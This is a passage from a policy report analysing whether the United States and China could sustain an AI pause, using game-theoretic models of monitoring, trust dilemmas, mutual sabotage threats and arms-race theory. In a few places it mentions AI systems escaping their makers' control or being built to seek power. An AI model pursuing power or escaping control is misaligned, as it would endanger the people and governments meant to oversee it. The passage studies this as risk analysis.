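The window shrinks even while both countries comply, because they keep installing chips during the pause. In the example, their computing power doubles every six months, but their research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A secret programme that begins in the second year starts from the same capability as one that begins on the first day, but it has more compute, so it catches up sooner.

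To find out whether the countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gave each outcome a value:

1. A pause that both countries respect is worth 2.5 to each of them, before the cost of monitoring. A race is worth 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheat, and 0.6 to a rival that stays paused.
2. A cheat gets 3.2 if the rival finds out too late, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent.
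3. With a window of w months, this requires inspectors who would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of 0.383/w a month. Halving the window doubles the rate they need.
4. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, this buys a rate of 0.056 a month, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

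| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep the agreement going until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, they would never start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9. The countries could also make the agreement last longer by committing to the same safety research and verifying it. A safer pause is worth more to both, which in the example extends the agreement to month 25.5.

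#### Equal rivals

Agreeing to a pause is harder for two closely matched rivals than for a leader and a clear follower. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but remained six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the original price, but they could begin the pause if the price were halved.

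If two countries are equally capable, one that cheats by advancing in secret takes the lead at once. Whether an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, neither country will pay for the necessary monitoring even at the start. If a decisive lead requires a year of such progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4. The United States has much more compute than China, so their situation is closer to Gan's main example than to this one, but an agreement would become harder to keep if China closed the gap.

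Gan considered only two countries, but the same formulas give a rough idea of the effect of adding a third, equal rival. In the example, each country expects half of the control over the technology whether they race or both pause. With three countries, each would expect a third. If nothing else changes, a pause that everyone respects is worth 1.9 and a race 0.6, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The countries would need a response window of 14.4 months, but they have only 12. Restarting the race would also be worth no more to a victim than waiting, so it would have little reason to carry out the threat that the agreement depends on. A third country would probably change the danger of a race as well, so this extension is crude, but it agrees with the example of the sellers.

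#### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates in the example depend on the values assigned to survival and control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides those values. Deterrence is also weaker here than it sounds, because although cheating doesn't benefit a country on average, a country that tried it would succeed 68 percent of the time. And if each government expects the other to race, both will still race.

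The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be, because a danger that gives two governments a reason to cooperate can also make them unwilling to punish cheating. In the main example, the countries act as if a race had a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan used 80 percent instead, along with the lower risk of a completed pause, the leader preferred to stay paused even after discovering a breakout, so its threat to restart was not credible. The threat became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then lasted only until month 10.4. When a race carried a 28 percent risk, the threat was credible from the first day, but the countries gained so little from avoiding a race that the agreement failed almost immediately.

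Gan intended the calculation partly as a test for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

A five-year pause is far longer than any of the periods in the example. But the window closes in Gan's model because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep it open. Both countries would have to give up much more under such a treaty, since they use the same chips to serve customers.

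### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan considers only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a security risk as well. A state will give up a weapon only if it can check that its rival has done the same, but thorough checks also show the rival where a state keeps its forces and how an enemy might defeat them. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would reveal too much to be safe. Two states may then fail to agree on a limit even though both would prefer it to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

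The same conflict would arise with AI. Inspectors who count chips learn which buildings to sabotage in a war, and those who read training code learn how to build a better model. In Gan's model, halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. An agreement that made the leader's research more visible would presumably shorten the catch-up time, so some of the monitoring meant to protect the leader would reduce the time it has to respond. Plan A would be fully exposed to this problem because both countries would make their research transparent.

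Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states may keep AI chips in military data centres and bar foreigners from entering, so rivals cannot rule out a secret project even where none exists. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would like monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use of a model without being too invasive. If states did not trust that technology, they could disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm that the power was off. This would reveal very little, but the owners would lose all the income from running their models.

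With only two parties, fewer foreigners would see each side's secrets, but those who did would come from the rival it fears most. A neutral inspectorate that examined the data and reported only whether each side had complied might suit both better, though it would need people from outside the two parties to staff and trust it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though their agreements so far fall far short of a limit. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to hold the talks but, by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, also a good reason for Beijing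 to be cautious about them.

Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led a first exchange in September. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

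On 10 November, Bessent gave more detail about the plans, saying he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

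Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person taking part. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about their content, timing or application.

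The leaders' meeting was separate from the next formal round of the dialogue. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed that round for 27 November. That does not show that the round took place or produced anything.

None of these announcements limits training, computing power or the speed of development, and none provides for inspections. The incident channel could still help if an AI system accidentally attacked a hospital or a power grid, because a prompt explanation might keep the victim's government from taking the attack for an act of war. But the channel depends on each government reporting its own failures, so it would do little to reveal a secret project.

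Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the talks already have the fewest parties possible, and the obstacle is that one of them would have to accept second place. The American government was also trying to widen the gap during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them.

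### Companies and countries outside the room

A treaty between two governments would restrain AI only if both could control their own developers. Even the modest incident channel requires this control. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on when to share a report. To enforce a limit on training, each government would need powers to inspect, stop a training run and penalise the company responsible.

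The American government would have to change its policy to take on that role. Its White House Accord with technology companies is voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An American president could sign a limit, but China would have reason to ask how the government would enforce it at home.

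Mergers would help somewhat here, because a government would have fewer companies to supervise. But they would not reduce the number of chips or data centres, which inspectors would have to watch regardless of who owned them.

Barnett says a restraint would require governments to prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track newly produced chips so that only those centres received them. Governments would also have to restrict research that makes it possible to train dangerous models with less compute. Much of this looks feasible for a small group at present, because relatively few data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and a few factories make nearly all of the best chips. The group would have to be slightly larger than two, however, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and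 the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them. Neither trains leading models, but without their help the two main governments could not be sure where new chips went.

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump presented the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That fairly describes the companies at the frontier today, but over time more countries become able to build a model of any given capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take about 33,000 a year later at the low estimate and fewer than 2,000 at the high one. Even at the slower rate, fewer than 4,000 would be enough after three years. A compute limit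 that applies to two countries at first would eventually have to apply to many more, or be lowered enough to cover much smaller clusters everywhere.

Published models would bring in outsiders even faster. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. The two governments would therefore have to stop their companies from publishing dangerous models before the first one was released. This would hurt the Chinese companies more, since they rely more on open-weight releases.

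If two countries agreed to pause, a third that stayed out could benefit from their restraint while continuing its own research. How long the two could stay paused would depend on how much they trusted each other and how quickly the most advanced outsider was catching up. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough against a small number of such states, but that the arrangement could become unworkable if they had enough untracked hardware. States that expect a ban also have a reason to stockpile chips before it begins, so long public negotiations between the two largest powers could add to the number of outsiders they would later have to persuade.

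## Why two wary rivals may hold back without a treaty

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on talks and an incident channel, but not on a limit. Two rivals may still hold back if each expects to lose by pressing ahead. Writers give three reasons for holding back: an AI disaster would hit both rivals, either could disable the other's project, and two powers with no other rivals to watch may judge each other better. The first two reasons come from recent work on AI, and the third comes from a Cold War debate among political scientists.

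### A disaster that would hit both

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Future profits are discounted at rate r.

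Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2 a year, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year.

- If they pace together, they advance at half speed and never face the danger. Profits grow by g(α − β), or 0.05 a year, so pacing is worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 1/0.15, or about 6.7, to each.
- If they race together, profits grow by 0.1 a year until the disaster comes. Racing is worth 1/(hazard + 0.1) to each.

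The firms do equally well by racing together or pacing together when the hazard is 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. The model has two cutoffs for each firm's own choice. Pacing together becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), which is also 0.05. Racing together remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15.

| Hazard (per year) | Pacing together is worth | Racing together is worth | Equilibrium |
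|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Dropping to half speed lowers a firm's profit growth by 0.15 a year, but it gets 0.10 of that back if its rival slows down too. A leader that slows down alone loses the full 0.15, so it does so only if the danger it avoids is greater. At a hazard of 0.10, each firm is worth a quarter less if both race than if both pace, yet a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. Faster safety research would make restraint easier without reducing the number of firms. If g rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06.

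Pacing requires a leader to let its rival catch up, however. In this equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind runs at full speed until it draws level. By the model's formulas, a leader at the threshold would accept this at a hazard of 0.10 only if its lead were worth less than about two years of full-speed work, and at a hazard of 0.06 only if it were worth less than about four months. A leader further ahead would keep racing because it has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. For the United States, this kind of pacing would mean giving up its entire lead over China.

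How early the firms start also matters. If they have already passed the threshold, they have to pause and remain in danger until safety research catches up. At a hazard of 0.10, two equally capable firms would accept a wait of up to about 2.3 years, but would rather keep racing than wait longer.

#### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm can see the other's capabilities. Real developers know what their rivals have released, but not what they have built and kept private. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm can then speed up unseen until the lag has passed. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, the rival cannot catch up.

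The longer the lag, the more a rival gains by cheating. In the worked case, pacing can survive a lag of only about eight months at a hazard of 0.06, but about four years at 0.10. Above 0.15, it survives any lag. An outside evaluator who works inside a company and reports on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. The calculation is optimistic in treating an internal model as harmless until its developer deploys it.

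In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops development can never resume. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development ends no later than the point beyond which a firm left alone would also prefer to stop. If firms find out too slowly, the model has equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Distrust can also keep firms racing. Suppose each firm thinks the other may never stop, whatever happens. With low trust, endless racing is the only outcome. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin, and with high trust, endless racing becomes unlikely. Better monitoring does not always help when trust is intermediate, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. If both wait, neither stops early. Only very fast detection removes the temptation.

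#### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would rather race while the other pauses.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same claim about states. They start from the assumption, shared by advocates of an American race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that this would make the race dangerous even for the winner. A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept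 control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. A government that understood this would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrive at the same kind of game with different payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. The table compares both games with the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. Its last column gives the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which holding back is the better choice.

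| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| *Against racing to AGI* | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The payoffs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how bad it would be to race alone and win. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which restraint fails. The United States is 90 percent confident that it could control a superintelligence, and it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about its survival then goes ahead, because a 10 percent risk is smaller than a 20 percent risk. To hold back, it would have to be 90 percent sure of China's restraint instead of 11 percent. Their case for a trust dilemma therefore holds only if governments take war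 and the concentration of power, the other dangers of winning, as seriously as Katzke and Futerman do.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In this model, two players race to deploy an AI worth V. It is safe with probability π, deployment costs I, and a disaster costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player who deploys first;
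- −(1 − π)D for the other.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Let V be 100, π 0.8, I 10 and D 500. Going first is worth −30 and going second −100, so each player prefers to go first even though it expects a loss. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −130 and −200, but going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

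This result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If the rival might also wait, and neither loses anything when nobody deploys, the disaster no longer cancels out. With D at 500, a player does better to wait if it is more than 70 percent sure that its rival will wait too. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls to 35 percent. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, but only for a player who doesn't think the rival's AI is inevitable. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins and a large enough danger makes restraint stable.

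A worse potential disaster can even make players hurry more if they trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, a disaster with a loss of 500 makes going first worth an extra 50 to that player. A loss of 1,000 makes it worth an extra 100. Fear of a shared disaster restrains rivals only if each fears its own AI about as much as the other's.

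### The threat to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would hold back from building superintelligence for fear of how its rivals would respond. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Their responses could range from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

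This changes the choice in Tan's model, because a player who waits can now stop its rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it.

They do not expect the standoff to last without effort. In their view, rivals should make clear in advance which steps would provoke which response, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Rivals should also build large data centres far from cities and learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Finally, they should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that both would remain vulnerable.

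Threats work on governments that have something to lose, but may not work on a terrorist group or a reckless regime. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose licensing sales of advanced chips, tracking where the chips are, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring safeguards against misuse. These non-proliferation measures would keep out new entrants whom nobody could deter, but would not reduce the number of great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject an American bid for monopoly because it would provoke the attacks that the standoff is meant to prevent.

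#### Criticisms and replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. If AI makes computer systems much harder to break into, missiles may be the only credible threat left. A government could then wrongly conclude that a data centre held a forbidden project, attack it, and risk nuclear war. They add that even in wartime, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should improve their cyber capabilities so that they never need missiles. But a state that gets better at breaking into its rival's data centres also gives the rival a reason to protect them, and an agreement against fortification would have to hold despite that incentive.

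Rendall and colleagues think that even a race without such threats would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the comparison and say they cannot tell which situation carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

Deterrence also requires leaders on each side to expect the other to act and to understand what would make it act. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, which is why they want the threats to be explicit. They also list setting thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. Because AI improves in small steps, and the same chips can serve customers one month and train a dangerous model the next, a government could cross its rival's threshold without knowing where it was.

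The threat of sabotage may also weaken as the computing power needed for a given capability falls, because smaller projects are harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they intend the standoff to allow time for inspections, not to last for decades. They expect that states would accept inspections to avoid sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that deterrence and cooperation could reinforce each other in this way, but warns that hostility could ruin most cooperation.

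Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a standoff may lead developers to build AI systems more inclined to seek power, because each state wants AI that can prevail against a powerful adversary. But a standoff also slows development, which leaves more time for safety research. They recommend cooperation without reservation but leave open whether governments should pursue deterrence at all.

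Katzke and Futerman start from the same vulnerability of data centres but expect it to attract an attack. A government might think it could destroy a rival's project in a limited strike without starting a full-scale war. They think it would hold back only if it believed it could still win the race. A close race could then make such an attack less likely, but also lead the rivals to rush more.

### One opponent to watch

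Kenneth Waltz set out the case for a world with two great powers in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). He was writing about the United States and the Soviet Union, and gave four reasons why their rivalry was safer than one among several powers:

1. Neither could ignore events anywhere in the world, because a gain for one was a loss for the other. Threats did not grow unnoticed in some neglected region.
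2. They competed in everything, including economic growth and technology, so each noticed small changes in the other's position.
3. They lived with constant pressure and repeated crises. Waltz thought this healthy, since a crisis showed that one side was resisting the other early, before a larger war became likely.
4. Both were so much stronger than everyone else that they could absorb a shock, such as an ally changing sides, without fighting over it.

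In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz put more weight on uncertainty. When there are several great powers, each needs allies and has to guess who will support whom. An ally can drag a power into war, as Austria-Hungary did with Germany in 1914. Each power may also leave a threat for the others to deal with, as happened with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Two superpowers depend mainly on their own strength, which they can judge better than the loyalty of allies. Waltz conceded that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation because overreaction mostly costs money and leads to limited wars.

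Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They used "stability" to mean that no state comes to dominate, most states survive, and no large war breaks out. They thought additional powers increase stability in three ways.

When there are more powers, each has more possible relationships, and its opponent on one issue may be its partner on another. Hostility between any two is therefore less likely to spread to every issue. Powers also have limited attention, and a quarrel grows into a war only if they give it a lot of attention. A power that divides its attention equally among its rivals gives all of it to a single rival, but only a quarter to each of four.

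Deutsch and Singer also argued that arms races are less intense among several powers than between two. When there are only two powers, each has to assume that every new weapon on the other side is meant for itself. With several, each can treat part of a rival's build-up as aimed at somebody else, so it responds less strongly. Deutsch and Singer admitted that a world of many powers might also break down in the long run, as some powers disappeared and no new ones replaced them.

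The two sides meant slightly different things by stability. Waltz in 1979 called a system stable if it lasted and the number of great powers stayed the same. A two-power world can be stable in that sense and still have an expensive arms race throughout. Data on past wars have not settled the dispute.

Waltz could call overreaction the lesser evil because he expected it to waste money, but with AI it could mean training a more dangerous model sooner, which would itself be racing. Deutsch and Singer's argument about weapons applies almost unchanged, since an American government with one serious rival will tend to read every Chinese advance as a threat to the United States. The clarity Waltz saw in having a single rival is also weaker here, because governments cannot judge each other's unreleased models as well as they could judge armies. Having one opponent may still make a war by misunderstanding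 less likely, but it gives neither side a reason to slow down.

### What a third rival would change

A third competitor need not matter if all the firms fear the same disaster and can see one another. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms under perfect observation. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it, and the last one still racing would rather stop too. Their pacing model covers only two firms, but its danger depends on the most advanced firm. If the same held for three, two firms would gain no safety from being careful once the third had passed the threshold.

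Trust becomes harder to sustain. Suppose that a single racer is enough to bring about the payoffs of a race, and that each rival decides independently. The trust dilemmas above then require the following confidence in each rival:

| Number of rivals | Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | Payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 58% | 76% |

Going from one rival to two makes the biggest difference, but the number of rivals has no such effect in a race that players already believe is unstoppable. Tan expects the disaster to cancel out for any number of players because it hits them all alike, but leaves the formal proof to later work.

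A third state strengthens mutual deterrence but also makes it more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds it unacceptable. If each rival independently had a 60 percent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one of two rivals would stop it would be 84 percent. But if each had a 3 percent chance a year of attacking by mistake, adding the second rival would almost double the yearly risk of a mistaken attack. With three states, covert sabotage would also be harder to trace, as would cheating on a treaty, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong state.

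The standoff includes any state that could disrupt a project, whether or not it could build superintelligence itself. Katzke and Futerman name both Russia and China as nuclear powers that would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Limiting the AI race to the United States and China would therefore not remove Russia from the standoff.

Waltz preferred a world with two great powers and thought three especially bad, because two could easily combine against the other. In AI, two states that had fallen behind might pool their chips and researchers to overtake the leader, and the leader might speed up for fear that they would. Deutsch and Singer would expect a third power to ease the race somewhat, since each government would have to divide its attention between two rivals.

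## Why numbers may matter little when a government programme leads

The arguments about a third or fourth rival depend on governments responding to how many rivals they have. On the opposing view, a government programme would behave much the same with one serious rival as with several. No writer on AI seems to have set out this view in full, but its parts come from a theory of why states compete, studies of public agencies, and recent warnings about AI.

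### One feared rival is enough

States have no police to protect them, so each has to provide for its own safety. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how this can push a state into an arms race it does not want. Even if a rival's leaders are content with the present situation, they cannot bind their successors, who may be more ambitious. A state that waits for proof of hostility may be too weak to resist by the time it has that proof.

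In Jervis's example from 1903, the British army considered building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Britain and Russia both did, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. Even with only one rival to consider, the army's memo favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

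According to Jervis, the strongest force behind the security dilemma is a state's fear of being exploited if it holds back while its rival goes ahead. People who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage think such a state would lose its independence. *Against racing to AGI* set the payoff for holding back alone at 0, only slightly below the payoff for racing together. The table shows how sure a government must be of each rival's restraint when the payoff for holding back alone is below 0. It keeps the paper's other payoffs and the assumptions used earlier for several rivals.

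| Value of holding back alone | One rival | Two rivals | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 58% | 76% |
| −10 | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| −50 | 96% | 98% | 99% |

In the first row, going from two rivals to one makes restraint much easier. In the last row, the same change lowers the necessary confidence only from 98 to 96 percent, and few governments are that sure of an adversary's plans.

Jervis thought that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) summarises the theory using the same two conditions, which do not include the number of states. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws can help either to repair them or to exploit them.

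Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. Some fear that it could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or make a missile shield possible. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

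### Budgets, secrecy and momentum

Companies respond to the number of competitors partly because they need to make money, and one that cannot recover its costs eventually leaves the market. Taxes pay for a government programme, so it can continue as long as politicians believe the rival is dangerous. It is also free of some of the pressures that make companies careful. A secret military model has no customers who could leave if it proves unreliable, and courts may have no power to award damages against its builders.

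Companies have to show their models to the public to sell them, while a government could keep its best model hidden for years, leaving rivals to guess how capable it is. According to Jervis, states that think the attacker has the advantage cannot safely wait for clear evidence that the other side is building new weapons. They may also misread each other's reactions. He cites a 1949 Senate hearing where Secretary of State Dean Acheson argued that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that logic, Soviet objections to the treaty were evidence of bad intentions. An American government sure of its own good intentions could interpret China's response to its AI programme the same way.

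Secrecy would also make it hard to tell whether a competitor had left the race. A country that closed its public AI project might continue the work in a military laboratory, so a fall in the number of visible competitors would provide little reassurance.

A programme may also outlast the fear that started it. Jervis mentions in passing that states find it especially hard to cooperate when the armed forces and their suppliers, the military-industrial complex, want more weapons for their own reasons. In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), James Kurth described a "follow-on imperative" in American arms purchases. When a large aircraft or missile maker was about to run out of work, the government tended to give it a new contract, often for a similar weapon. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 American federal agencies that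 existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973.

An AI programme would probably gain the same kind of support. Data-centre builders, chip suppliers and politicians whose districts had the jobs would all lose something if it ended. A president who had promised to win the race would find it awkward to announce that no competitors remained.

### The case for an American programme

The best-known argument for an American race to superintelligence comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*. These systems would transform every field of science and technology, and so give their owner a decisive military advantage. In the chapter *The Free World Must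 Prevail*, Aschenbrenner warned that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

He predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He also wanted much stronger protection against spies, since American safety work would achieve little if another country stole the model and ignored the precautions.

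Aschenbrenner addressed the danger of losing control by arguing that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to spend extra time on safety, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object, as Katzke and Futerman do, that such a project could provoke an attack or help a would-be dictator at home. They add that the plan depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

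The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan-style programme on 19 November 2024. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations to Congress, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies. The programme would therefore have given American developers a common national goal and a common source of funding, without necessarily reducing their number.

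The Commission justified its proposed programme by pointing to a single rival, China. Its report described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the lead varying by field, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. That does not make him wrong, but such connections worry people who study momentum in arms programmes.

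American policy since then has been less consistent than the government's rhetoric. In 2025 the Trump administration published its plan to win the race and promised to remove regulatory barriers. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data to build AI for scientific research. His order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up science, not to acquire AGI, and private companies still build the leading American models. Meanwhile, the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which Rendall and colleagues see as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

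### Starting a race with someone who is not running

*Against racing to AGI* breaks the case for racing down into four assumptions:

1. AGI is technically possible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing, or is likely to.

One rival is enough to satisfy the fourth assumption. A government that accepted all four would have a reason to race against a single state, even if several others dropped out.

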